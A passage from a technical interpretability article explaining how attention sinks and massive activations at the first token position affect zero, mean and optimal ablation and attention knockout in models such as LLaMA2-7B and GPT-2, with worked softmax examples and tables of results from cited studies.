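of the attention, leaving 12% for the others. If the sink's score falls to 0, all 21 tokens receive the same weight, and the twenty others together have 95%. Their total share has risen about eightfold, although their own scores haven't changed.

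Write $a$ for the share of attention on the sink, $v_0$ for the sink's value vector and $m$ for the average of the other values, weighted by the attention among those positions. The head's weighted sum is

$$a\, v_0 + (1 - a)\, m$$

In the first attention layer after the edit, the other positions have not changed yet, so $m$ is the same as before. Since $v_0$ is normally small, the head wrote about $0.12\,m$ before the edit. It now writes about $0.95\,m$, plus a small contribution from whatever remains at position 0. The heads that wrote the least on this input change the most. For a head with 99% of its attention on the sink, the same calculation gives a 95-fold increase.

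The edit also removes the sink's own contribution, $a\,v_0$. Sun and colleagues (2024) isolated this part of the attention output in LLaMA2-7B on prompts such as "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." In any one layer, the contribution from the tokens with massive activations was almost identical at every later position, and very similar across prompts. Zeroing the massive activations both removes this near-constant contribution and redirects the attention, so we can't tell from the collapse how much damage each change does. Replacing only the sink's value vector would separate the two effects.

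A single edit is enough to break the model because the residual stream carries the altered vector into every later layer. According to Sun and colleagues (2026), intermediate layers typically add values to the massive coordinates that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations themselves, so they can't replace what was removed. LLaMA2-7B has 30 more layers after the edit, with 32 heads each, so 960 heads read the altered vector. After the first of these layers, the later positions also contain mixtures that the heads would normally have kept out. The next layer computes its queries, keys and values from those mixtures, so from then on $m$ is wrong as well.

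The perplexity experiment tests only the two ends of this chain, but other work supports the steps in between. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that attention sinks emerge in the layer after the one that creates the massive activations. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in the Japanese-language paper *Attention SinkおよびMassive Activationの発生機序の分解*, saw the same order when they swapped the BOS token in Llama-3.2-3B with a word from the middle of the text. The word now at position 0 had a massive activation by layer 2 and became a sink in layer 3.

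### Four ways to zero the first position

"We zeroed the first position" can describe several operations that act on different parts of the vector. Their results can be explained by what they leave for later layers to use.

| Zeroed at position 0 | What remains | Effect on the sink |
|---|---|---|
| Massive coordinates, LLaMA2-13B | The rest of the vector, which normalization amplifies | Probably lost; the model collapses |
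| First layer's MLP output, LLaMA3 8B | The embedding and the first layer's attention output | The sink rate falls to 0 |
| Token embedding, GPT-2 | The vector for position 0 | Keeps 99.7% of its attention |
| Whole residual vector, Llama models | Nothing | Probably weaker, but still present |

**The MLP output.** Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prevented the massive activations from forming in the first place. In LLaMA3 8B, they removed the first layer's MLP output at the BOS position and kept everything else:

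$$x_0^{(\ell+1)} = x_0^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}^{(\ell)}(x_0)$$

The sink rate is the fraction of heads in a layer that give BOS at least 30% of their attention on average. It is normally between 0.85 and 1.0 once the sink has formed, but with the MLP output removed it stayed at 0 throughout the network. The BOS vector was at most twice as long as other tokens' vectors, when it is normally about a hundred times as long. The entropy of the hidden state, which is low when one direction dominates it, stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

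Without the massive activations, BOS looks like an ordinary token, and heads treat it as one. BOS can still receive some attention when the sink rate is 0, because a head that gives it 29% doesn't count. Still, this is the most direct evidence that heads in a trained model stop using position 0 as a sink when the massive activations are missing.

The size of the effect depends on how many layers build the massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build them in several stages. Removing one stage only partly reduced the dominance of the BOS vector, and they had to remove all the stages to eliminate it.

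Researchers who zero a whole MLP layer to find out what it does usually include position 0. In LLaMA2-7B, zeroing the second layer's MLP output at every position would remove the massive activations and probably ruin the model's performance on any task, so they would learn very little about what that layer does with words.

Zeroing the token embedding at position 0 in GPT-2 has almost no effect on the sink, because the learned position vector still marks that position. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink to this vector.

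GPT-2 also has bias terms in its queries and keys, $b_Q$ and $b_K$. Leaving out normalization and the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$(x_i W_Q + b_Q)(x_j W_K + b_K)^\top$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms. Two of them don't depend on $j$, so they raise or lower all of a query's scores equally and the softmax ignores them. One depends on both positions. The remaining term is

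$$\Delta_j = b_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top$$

This term depends only on the position that receives the attention, so it acts as a fixed bias toward position $j$, regardless of the content at other positions. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that it is far larger for position 0 than for any other position, across the heads in most of the deeper layers.

Given the vector for position 0, the first layer's MLP writes very large values into coordinates 138, 378 and 447, which get the most weight in the product of the query bias and the key matrix. Ran-Milo and colleagues approximate the resulting signal by passing the position vector through the MLP alone. At position 0, this approximation has a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the position vector's actual contribution to the MLP layer's output. When they included the first layer's attention and normalization, the median similarity was 0.76, so the account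 is simplified but decent.

They tested it on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each passage to position 0, over all heads in layers 4 to 11.

| Intervention | Attention to position 0 | Share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Zero three random columns of the key matrices | 0.563 | 100% |
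| Zero the first token's embedding | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Swap the raw position signals of positions 0 and 1 after the first MLP | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Zero the key-matrix columns for the three massive coordinates | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Skip every MLP | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Zero the query bias in every layer | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of positions 0 and 1 | 0.035 | 6.2% |
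| Give position 0 the vector for position 1 | 0.017 | 3.0% |

If every token spread its attention evenly, position 0 would receive about 0.034 on this measure. The last two interventions bring it down to that level or below, so they leave no sink there at all. Zeroing the token embedding leaves the whole pathway intact: the position vector is still there, the MLP still turns it into massive activations, and the query bias still matches the resulting key. (The model does lose the first word, of course. The measure only covers attention.)

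Ran-Milo and colleagues describe each part of the circuit as necessary. That is a bit strong, because the sink keeps 45% of its attention without the query bias and 65% without the three columns. They acknowledge that something else must contribute. They also point out that other architectures have sinks despite lacking one or more of these parts, so the GPT-2 circuit can't be universal.

The embedding result should not carry over to Llama models, because they add no position vector. When Kiya and Ohashi replaced BOS with another word in Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-2-7B, both models still had a sink at position 0 after a few layers. They didn't replace it with zeros, though, so their finding may not apply to zero ablation.

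If a researcher sets the whole residual vector at position 0 of a Llama model to zero (all 4,096 numbers), it stays at exactly zero for the rest of the network. Normalization leaves it at zero because implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The attention and MLP layers have no bias terms, so the query, key and value at this position are zero, and the layers add only zeros to the vector. Zeroing the token embedding at this position has the same effect from the first layer onwards.

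Every head now finds a zero key and a zero value at position 0. The score is 0 whatever the query, and the head's weighted sum becomes

$$\frac{\sum_{j \ge 1} e^{s_j} v_j}{1 + \sum_{j \ge 1} e^{s_j}}$$

This is equivalent to a softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator, so a head can still output almost nothing. Sun and colleagues (2024) note that adding a zero key and a zero value is equivalent to the same softmax.

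How well this works as a substitute depends on the other scores, which tend to be negative in LLaMA2-7B. If the sink's score is 0.5 and twenty other tokens each score −4.5, the gap is 5, as in the earlier example, and the sink again gets 88% of the attention. A zero key lowers the sink's score to 0, which still gives the sink 82%. The other tokens' share rises from 12% to 18%, a factor of about 1.5. If zeroing only the massive coordinates lowers the sink's score to −4.5, the other tokens' share rises eightfold.

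So erasing the whole vector may do less damage than erasing two numbers in it. This is only a prediction from scores averaged over heads. Some heads will have higher scores for ordinary tokens, and every head loses the constant that the sink used to supply. But the experiment would take little compute, and it would help to show whether the model depends on the contents of this position or mainly on having somewhere to put its attention.

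The GPT-2 table weakly supports this. Zeroing the three columns keeps the massive coordinates out of the keys, but they still shrink the other coordinates during normalization. The key at position 0 must then consist largely of constant bias terms, yet the sink keeps 65% of its attention. The argument about exact zeros doesn't apply to GPT-2, because its bias terms would give a zeroed position a non-zero key and its MLPs would start writing to that position again.

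### Models that survive zeroing

The 2024 result came from two models of the same family. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* repeated the experiment in 2025 on 18 models, one of which (OLMo-2-7B) had no massive activations to zero. These are the WikiText perplexities for the others, with a BOS token.

| Model | Normal | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ |
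| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
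| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 |

Six models collapse, three become at least ten times worse, and eight get worse by 11% or less. The damage can be larger on other text. Gemma-3-1B, for example, loses 27% on the books in PG-19. Setting the massive activations to their means instead of zero makes almost no difference on WikiText in any model.

The paper found no clear indicator of which models would collapse. Most of the models without gated MLPs, such as GPT-2 and OPT, were not harmed, but Falcon-7B was. Phi-4 was barely harmed even though it has gated MLPs. Collapse was more common when the massive activations rise abruptly in the first few layers, stay constant and then fall abruptly near the end, but this pattern is weak, and Gemma-7B is an exception.

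That pattern suggests that some models keep working because the edit didn't really remove their massive activations. The edit zeroes them only once, at the layer where they first appear. In LLaMA2-7B, a single early MLP writes almost the whole value, so zeroing it there removes it for good. In Phi-2 and OPT, the massive activations accumulate over many layers, and in Falcon-2-11B they grow in several steps, so later layers may build them up again. The partial effects in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B also fit this explanation. It can't be the full explanation, though, because massive activations also keep growing with depth in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-4B, and both of those models do badly after the edit.

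Another possibility is that the sink doesn't need the massive coordinates in some models. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, zeroing the massive activations raises perplexity from 6.38 to 7.09, but leaving out the BOS token raises it to 122.60. The model depends on having BOS at the start, and whatever it depends on mostly survives the zeroing. The lower half of the table therefore doesn't show that position 0 is dispensable in those models. Measuring attention to position 0 after the edit would show whether the sink was still there.

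Training experiments confirm that a model can have attention sinks without massive activations. Sun and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their normalization. The standard design had a largest activation of 3,818, sinks in 46.0% of heads and a perplexity of 10.1. Normalizing the output of each block as well reduced the largest activation to 520, with sinks in 44.7% of heads and a perplexity of 9.8. Replacing normalization with a bounded function applied to each coordinate separately reduced it to 153, with sinks in 61.0% of heads and a perplexity of 10.0. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) also reports that sinks remained when massive activations were suppressed during training, and proposes that massive activations help keep gradients stable. If so, a trained model could contain massive activations that its predictions no longer depend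 on.

These results are consistent with the collapse of LLaMA2-7B. A model trained without massive activations can learn another way to form a sink. LLaMA2-7B learned to use them, and its weights can't adapt when they are removed after training.

Weakening a sink also has very different effects from removing it. In the softmax example, lowering the sink's score from 5 to 4.5 increases the other tokens' share by half, while lowering it to 0 increases their share eightfold. Shi and colleagues weakened the sink in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B by masking coordinates of the attention input that had large normalization weights. With 10% of the coordinates masked and no further training, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 64.4% to 64.9%.

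Zhu and colleagues found something similar when they let BOS attend to the whole prompt at one layer. The sink weakened and more attention went to the prompt, yet Gemma-3-12B's average accuracy on four image-and-text benchmarks rose from 72.7% to 73.9%. These gains are small, and both methods change what position 0 contains as well as how much attention it gets, so the weaker sink may not have caused them. But the results make it unlikely that models need all the attention they give to position 0.

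## Mean ablation: which average, over which positions

Mean ablation requires choosing what to average over. Ablating position 0 with a per-position mean often changes nothing. But a pooled mean, a single vector for all positions, can spread position 0's massive activations to every position it replaces.

### One mean for each position

Take $N$ prompts that begin with the same BOS token. Later tokens can't affect position 0, so any component has the same activation $c$ there on every prompt. Its per-position mean is

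$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} n_0(x_k) = \frac{1}{N}\, N c = c$$

The ablation replaces $c$ with $c$, so it has no effect, just like resample ablation. The same is true of every position in a longer shared prefix.

A single prompt gives the exact mean at the beginning-of-sequence position, but at other positions the number of prompts matters. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested a published GPT-2 small circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary, and found that its faithfulness rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts.

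Miller and colleagues say mean and resample ablation delete information that varies across prompts and preserve information that is constant. They show why this matters with a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection gives an attention head information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under resample ablation, which preserves it. A per-position mean would also preserve the information, but a mean pooled over positions would not, because it assigns every position the same value.

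If the prompts begin with different words, the per-position mean at position 0 differs from the original activation. In models where the first position has massive activations whatever the token is, the mean keeps them and averages out information about which word came first. Sun and colleagues found that replacing only the massive activations with their means did not harm the model's performance.

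Prompts of different lengths cause two further problems. First, if the software pads them on the left, the BOS tokens end up in different columns, and averaging by column mixes sinks with ordinary tokens. Second, only the longest prompts reach the last positions. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that if only one prompt reaches a position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation. They therefore used a single average for all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

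### One mean for all positions

In LLaMA2-7B, the two massive activations at position 0 average about 2,557 and −1,507. Suppose a prompt has twenty tokens and the other nineteen have values near zero in those coordinates. The pooled mean is then

$$\frac{2{,}557}{20} \approx 128 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{-1{,}507}{20} \approx -75$$

The first of these is still over 600 times the median activation of 0.2. (A full stop in the prompt would raise it further, because this model has a second sink there.)

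The second layer's MLP writes the massive activations, so mean-ablating its output with a pooled mean would add roughly these two values to the residual stream at every position. Suppose the rest of the vector at a content position has length 30. The two added values have a combined length of 148, which brings the total to about 151. Normalization rescales the vector to length 64, and the two coordinates become 54.0 and −31.9, compared with 55.1 and −32.5 at the real sink. The content position now has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the sink's direction, and its own content has shrunk to about a fifth of its usual size.

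The contamination depends heavily on the length of the prompts:

| Tokens per prompt | Largest coordinate of the pooled mean | After adding it and normalizing | Cosine with the sink's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 128 | 54.0 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 25.6 | 38.8 | 0.70 |
| 512 | 5.0 | 10.5 | 0.19 |
| 4,096 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.02 |

At about 100 tokens, the massive activations and the ordinary content contribute equally to the mean. The problem is worse with the 15- or 20-token prompts that circuit researchers often use, because the massive activations make up more of the mean.

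Pooling the residual stream causes the same problem once the massive activations have appeared. Pooling a head's output should be much safer, because its output at position 0 comes only from the sink's own value vector, which is usually small. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that the sink's value vector is small in LLaMA2-7B-Chat too.

An experiment on a speech-recognition model suggests that a content position that points in the sink's direction would become a sink. In *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues (2025) took a fine-tuned Llama 3.2-3B and rotated an ordinary token's vector to point in the BOS token's direction, without changing its length. The token became a sink and developed massive activations. They also rotated two existing sinks in the middle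 of the sequence towards nearby ordinary tokens, and both stopped being sinks. The evidence covers only a few tokens in a model adapted to audio and video, but it directly tests the effect of a vector's direction.

If the same happens under mean ablation, copying the sink's massive activations to other positions draws attention away from ordinary tokens, whereas zeroing those activations sends ordinary tokens too much. In the earlier example, the sink has a score of 5 and twenty other tokens have scores of 0. If five of those tokens also acquire scores of 5, the share of attention on the fifteen untouched tokens falls from 8.9% to 1.7%. The model's answer could then get worse even if it didn't depend on the five ablated tokens.

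The same edit may have little effect on position 0 after normalization. Its largest coordinate drops from 2,557 to 128, but normalization discards length and keeps direction. If the rest of its vector also has a length of about 30, the calculation is the same as for a content position, and the two coordinates normalize to 54.0 and −31.9, 98% of their normalized values before the edit. Its key should therefore still attract attention, at least in the next layer. Zero ablation leaves nothing in these coordinates for normalization to scale up.

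The smaller vector is less stable in later layers. *OrthoRank* (2025) found that in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, the sink's normalized vector hardly changes from layer to layer once the sink has formed. This is presumably because later layers add little compared with the vector's length before normalization. The smaller vector is about 20 times shorter, so the same addition turns it about 20 times as far.

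The late MLP that normally cancels the massive activations could also overshoot. Its normalized input is almost the same as usual, so it may still write about −2,557 into a coordinate that now holds only 128. The same could happen at contaminated content positions, including the final one, where the model makes its prediction.

The size of the massive activations, the rotation results and the stability of the sink's direction are measurements. The values after averaging and normalization are calculated from those measurements and an assumed length of 30. The effect of the resulting vectors on the heads and the late MLP is a prediction, which a researcher could check by plotting attention after a pooled ablation.

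A similar mistake has affected at least one published analysis, though not an ablation. An earlier version of *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) included the BOS token's embedding for one model and an end-of-sequence token's for another, according to its erratum. Both embeddings are outliers with much larger norms. Excluding them hardly changed one of the two main analyses, but raised the estimated effective dimension of the representations in the other.

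### Two ways to leave position 0 out

Researchers can leave position 0 out of the average, and they can leave it out of the set of positions they replace. These are separate decisions. For the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B in the middle layers, with short prompts, one would expect:

| Position 0 in the average | Position 0 replaced | Result at position 0 | Result at replaced content positions |
|---|---|---|---|
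| Yes | Yes | Shorter vector, similar direction | Resemble sinks |
| Yes | No | Unchanged | Resemble sinks |
| No | Yes | Massive activations lost | Ordinary average |
| No | No | Unchanged | Ordinary average |

It's easy to end up with the combination in the third row by accident. Someone notices the outlier and excludes it from the average, but then writes that average to every position, including position 0. This does more damage at position 0 than an average that includes the outlier, because it removes the massive activations almost as thoroughly as zeroing them. The model would probably collapse.

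Li and Janson choose separately which positions to average over and which to replace. They never replace position 0 in their zero, mean or optimal ablations, because it can't distinguish between inputs and is "more appropriately viewed as a structural part of the architecture". In their circuit experiments, they start from an average over positions after the ninth, since earlier positions may have peculiarities of their own. They then write the resulting constant to every position from 1 onwards, including positions 1 to 9, which the average excludes.

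One can also average by token instead of by position. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) approximates each head's output for a given token by averaging the head's attention over a corpus. Replacing every head's output with this approximation left the loss unchanged early in the training of three Pythia models, but began to change it around the time induction heads formed.

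If BOS occurs only at the start of a text, averaging activations separately for each token gives BOS a mean equal to its actual activation. GPT-2 uses the same token to mark document boundaries, so if the texts contain these boundaries, the token's mean would mix activations from position 0 with activations from later positions.

### What a head copies from the sink

So far, the edits have included position 0 or used its activations. But ablating a head at a later position also involves the sink, because part of the head's output comes from there. As before, let $a$ be the share of attention on the sink, $v_0$ the sink's value vector and $m$ the weighted average of the other values. The head's weighted sum and its mean over prompts are

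$$a\,v_0 + (1-a)\,m \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[a]\,v_0 + \mathbb{E}[(1-a)\,m]$$

When every prompt starts with the same BOS token, $v_0$ is constant and factors out of the average. If the head always gives the sink about 88% of its attention, mean ablation keeps the $0.88\,v_0$ contribution and removes only the variation around the average. Zero ablation removes that contribution too.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of reasoning models, makes the same distinction. It splits a head's output into an average part and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The study nevertheless prefers zero ablation for its purposes. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter model solving competition mathematics, per-position mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads.

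The average part includes anything that the averaged activations have in common, which isn't always a constant from the sink. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studied neurons in GPT-2 small that become active when an induction head copies repeated text. Replacing the head's output with its mean over the second half of the sequence, where the text repeats, lowered one neuron's activation only from about 9 to about 8. Making the head attend to BOS instead lowered it to about 4. The mean came from positions where induction was happening, so it probably preserved a signal that induction was under way.

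To isolate the sink's contribution, one has to replace only the term $a\,v_0$ and leave the rest of the head's output alone. Ohashi, Kiya and colleagues (2026), in the Japanese-language paper *注意機構における Attention Sink のバイアス項的解釈*, do this with a method called Static Sink Patching. For each layer, they add up what all the heads copy from the first token to position $i$ and call it $u_{\text{sink},i}$. They average this over positions and over 100 web texts of 512 tokens each to get a constant $\mu$, then change the attention output $y_i$ to

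$$y_i - u_{\text{sink},i} + \mu$$

The control edit leaves out $\mu$, which deletes the sink's contribution. The table shows how much perplexity rises on 100 other texts when each edit is applied in every layer.

| Model | Normal perplexity | Constant instead of sink's contribution | Sink's contribution deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 6.94 | +0.16 | +2.38 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.00 | +0.28 | +1.75 |
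| Qwen3-8B-Base | 10.44 | +7.31 | +4.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.25 | +2.31 | +1.31 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 11.81 | +6.81 | +58.19 |

In Mistral and Llama 2, replacing the real contribution with the constant works nearly as well as keeping it, though deleting it does damage. In Pythia, the constant prevents 88% of the damage from deletion but still leaves a substantial loss. In both Qwen models, using the constant does more damage than deletion.

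Ohashi and colleagues suggest that explicit bias terms in a model's attention layers can supply the constant part, so what the model copies from the sink varies more. Pythia and Qwen2.5 have such terms and the other three models do not. This explanation doesn't fit the results very well, because Qwen3 does worst with the constant despite having no bias terms, and Pythia benefits greatly from it despite having them. Ohashi and colleagues acknowledge that the Qwen results need further analysis.

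The effect depends more on which layers are edited. Using the constant only in the middle 40% of layers left perplexity unchanged in Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen3, and raised it by 0.19 in Qwen2.5 and 1.38 in Pythia. Using it in the first 30% of layers raised perplexity by 6.19 in Qwen3 and 10.56 in Pythia. In the earliest layers, the massive activations have not yet formed and heads may attend to the first token less uniformly, so a single constant is a poorer substitute there.

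These results also help explain why zeroing the massive activations ruins Llama 2's predictions. Zeroing removes the constant from the sink and also redirects attention to other tokens. Ohashi and colleagues' control removes only the constant, since the attention weights within each edited layer still include the sink. The control raises perplexity from 7.00 to 8.75, whereas zeroing the same model's massive activations made it infinite in Sun and colleagues' experiment and over 8,000 in the later replication. The experiments used different texts, and zeroing also disables Llama 2's second sink, but the difference is so large that most of the damage must come from something other than the missing constant, probably the redirected attention.

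The constant is not negligible, though. In most layers of all five models, the sink's contribution was 0.2 to 0.5 times as long as the combined contribution of all other tokens. It also varied little, with deviations from $\mu$ making up roughly 1% to 10% of its squared length.

Removing this constant from a single head may hardly matter. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated heads one at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Ablating the heads that attended most to BOS consistently had minimal effect on scores. Deleting the constant in every layer at once is a much larger intervention, and perplexity is probably a more sensitive measure than exam scores.

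### The case of head L12H3

A small 2026 experiment shows how much the choice between zero and mean ablation can matter. A researcher trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into thousands of more interpretable features, on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. The researcher then ablated heads in layer 12 one at a time, on 2,000 synthetic sequences with a repeated token, to find which head drove the feature.

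| Head in layer 12 | Change in feature, zero ablation | Change in feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 (L12H3) seemed to drive the feature under zero ablation, and the researcher had begun to write this up as a clean circuit, but the effect disappeared under mean ablation. For another feature, the two methods agreed, and ablating head 6 caused a drop of about 30% with either one.

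The feature evidently depends on something in head 3's average output. This could be a constant that the head copies from BOS, which mean ablation would preserve and zero ablation would remove. But the experiment didn't test whether the sink was the cause, and the reported results don't include how much head 3 attends to BOS.

Another possible explanation is that the average preserved a signal about repetition, as with the neurons in GPT-2 small, because every sequence contained a repetition. The researcher's own explanation is that the network behaves unpredictably when an output is exactly zero, because this never occurs in training. The effect sizes also come from a single run on one layer of one model.

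Deleting only BOS's contribution to head 3's output would distinguish between these explanations. If the feature still fell by about 57%, the constant from the sink would be responsible. The test should include a BOS token because *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* found no massive activations in this model without one.

### The least harmful constant

Zero and the mean are both convenient choices of constant, but neither is necessarily the one that disturbs the model least. Li and Janson propose to find that constant by optimization. For a component $A$, let $M_A(X, a)$ be the model's output on prompt $X$ when $a$ replaces the component's activation. Optimal ablation uses

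$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\, L\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

The loss $L$ measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original ones, and is zero when they are identical. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. Let $g(a)$ be the expected loss when the activation is replaced with the constant $a$. Zero and mean ablation each give the value of $g$ at one point, and resampling from an independent prompt gives an average of $g$ over many points. None of these can be lower than the minimum of $g$.

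Li and Janson use this to separate two effects of an ablation: deletion, which removes information about the prompt that the model needs, and spoofing, which inserts a value that misleads or confuses later layers. Replacing a component's output with any constant deletes all of its information about the prompt, so any loss a method causes beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, the optimal loss for the median component was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 33.0% of that from mean ablation. These losses don't include damage to position 0, because their zero, mean and optimal ablations left it alone and resampling has no effect there.

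If all prompts start with BOS, setting $a$ to the original activation $c$ at the sink (position 0) leaves the predictions unchanged. The loss is then zero, the lowest possible value, so $c$ is an optimal constant. Li and Janson fix the constant there at $c$. Optimal ablation therefore assigns position 0 no importance, even in a model that collapses when its massive activations are zeroed. This is consistent with what the method measures, since the position holds no information that distinguishes one prompt from another.

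In models with massive activations, a single constant used at every position would have to attract attention at position 0 but not at content positions. Li and Janson avoid this conflict by replacing only the later positions.

For a head that attends mostly to the sink, the optimal constant at a later position should be close to what the head writes at rest, and may also be close to the mean. Li and Janson show that the mean is optimal if the rest of the model is linear and the loss is squared error. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) similarly finds that, under a quadratic approximation, the best constant for a head at each position is its sample mean at that position. It adds that one can build these constants into the model's bias terms only after averaging them over positions, because a bias is the same at every position.

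The mean works less well for a head with two distinct states. Suppose a head attends to the sink in 70% of prompts and copies a name in the other 30%. Its mean output is a mixture of the two that the head never produces. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) proposes using the most common value of each coordinate instead, which for this head would probably be close to its output when it attends to the sink. Ablating a random half of these coordinates in Mistral 7B reduced next-token accuracy from 60.1% to 51.3% with this method, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. The differences are small, probably because most of the coordinates are centred on zero.

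Unlike simpler averages, the constant fitted in optimal ablation could activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task, which would make the ablated component look less important than it is. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely for complex tasks, since a model would waste capacity by keeping so many spare mechanisms.

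## Cutting or redirecting attention to the first position

A researcher can change how later positions attend to position 0 without editing its activations. The usual method is attention knockout, which masks an attention score before the softmax. When the masked position is a sink, the head loses whatever it copied from there and copies more from every other position, often several times more. This increase can easily have a larger effect than the loss.

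### Three ways to cut the connection

Take one head at one later position. As before, $a$ is its share of attention on the sink, $v_0$ is the sink's value vector and $m$ is the weighted average of the other values. Three edits, which papers often describe in similar words, give different results:

| Edit | Weight on position 0 | Other weights | Head's weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $a$ | as they were | $a\,v_0 + (1-a)\,m$ |
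| Block the score before the softmax | 0 | divided by $1-a$ | $m$ |
| Zero the weight after the softmax | 0 | unchanged | $(1-a)\,m$ |
| Replace the value with $v'$ | $a$ | unchanged | $a\,v' + (1-a)\,m$ |

Zeroing the weight gives this position the same output as replacing the value with zeros. Blocking the score changes the output much more if the head was attending mostly to the first position. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes $1-a$ as a gate, because when $v_0$ is near zero, the head's output grows as attention moves off the sink and shrinks as attention moves onto it. Blocking the score raises $1-a$ to 1, which opens the gate fully.

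Suppose a head at the final position of a prompt places 70% of its attention on position 0, 20% on the subject of the sentence and 10% on the other positions.

| Edit | Position 0 | Subject | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Block the subject | 87.5% | 0 | 12.5% |
| Block position 0 | 0 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Block both | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Zero both weights after the softmax | 0 | 0 | 10% |

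The softmax redistributes the freed attention in proportion to the remaining weights. If we block only the subject, position 0 receives 17.5 of the 20 freed percentage points, and the rest of the prompt rises only from 10% to 12.5%. Leaving the sink unblocked therefore comes close to the experiment's aim of removing only the subject. If we block both, the rest of the prompt gets ten times its normal weight. If the model's answer then gets worse, we can't tell whether the cause is the missing subject or the extra weight on the other words.

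One can also see this in a formula for the effect of a knockout. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, wanted to know which heads a vision-language model uses to look at an image, and running a separate knockout for every head was too expensive. They treated the logit of the target word as linear in the attention weights. If $G_j$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weight on position $j$, and $\bar{G} = \sum_k A_k G_k$, then blocking a set of positions $R$ lowers the logit by about

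$$\frac{\sum_{j \in R} A_j\,(G_j - \bar{G})}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} A_j}$$

The denominator comes from the renormalization. On image tokens, the head rankings from this estimate almost perfectly matched those from exact knockouts, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.999 in each of six models.

Wahba and colleagues didn't apply the formula to sinks, but it's easy to do. If $v_0$ is zero, changing the weight on it does nothing directly, so $G_0 = 0$ and the estimated drop is

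$$-\frac{a}{1-a}\,\bar{G}$$

Nothing about the sink's contents is left in this expression. $\bar{G}$ measures how much the head's other values currently push towards the answer, so at $a = 0.7$ the knockout adds 2.3 times the head's existing push. If that push was helpful, blocking the sink makes the answer more likely, and if it was slightly harmful, the harm more than triples. (This holds only within the linear approximation, which is likely to be poor for changes of this size.)

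Replacing $v_0$ or blocking attention to position 0 should normally apply only to queries at later positions. Position 0 can attend only to itself, so replacing $v_0$ for every query also changes the attention output at position 0. Blocking attention to position 0 for every query leaves position 0 with a softmax over no positions, which is undefined.

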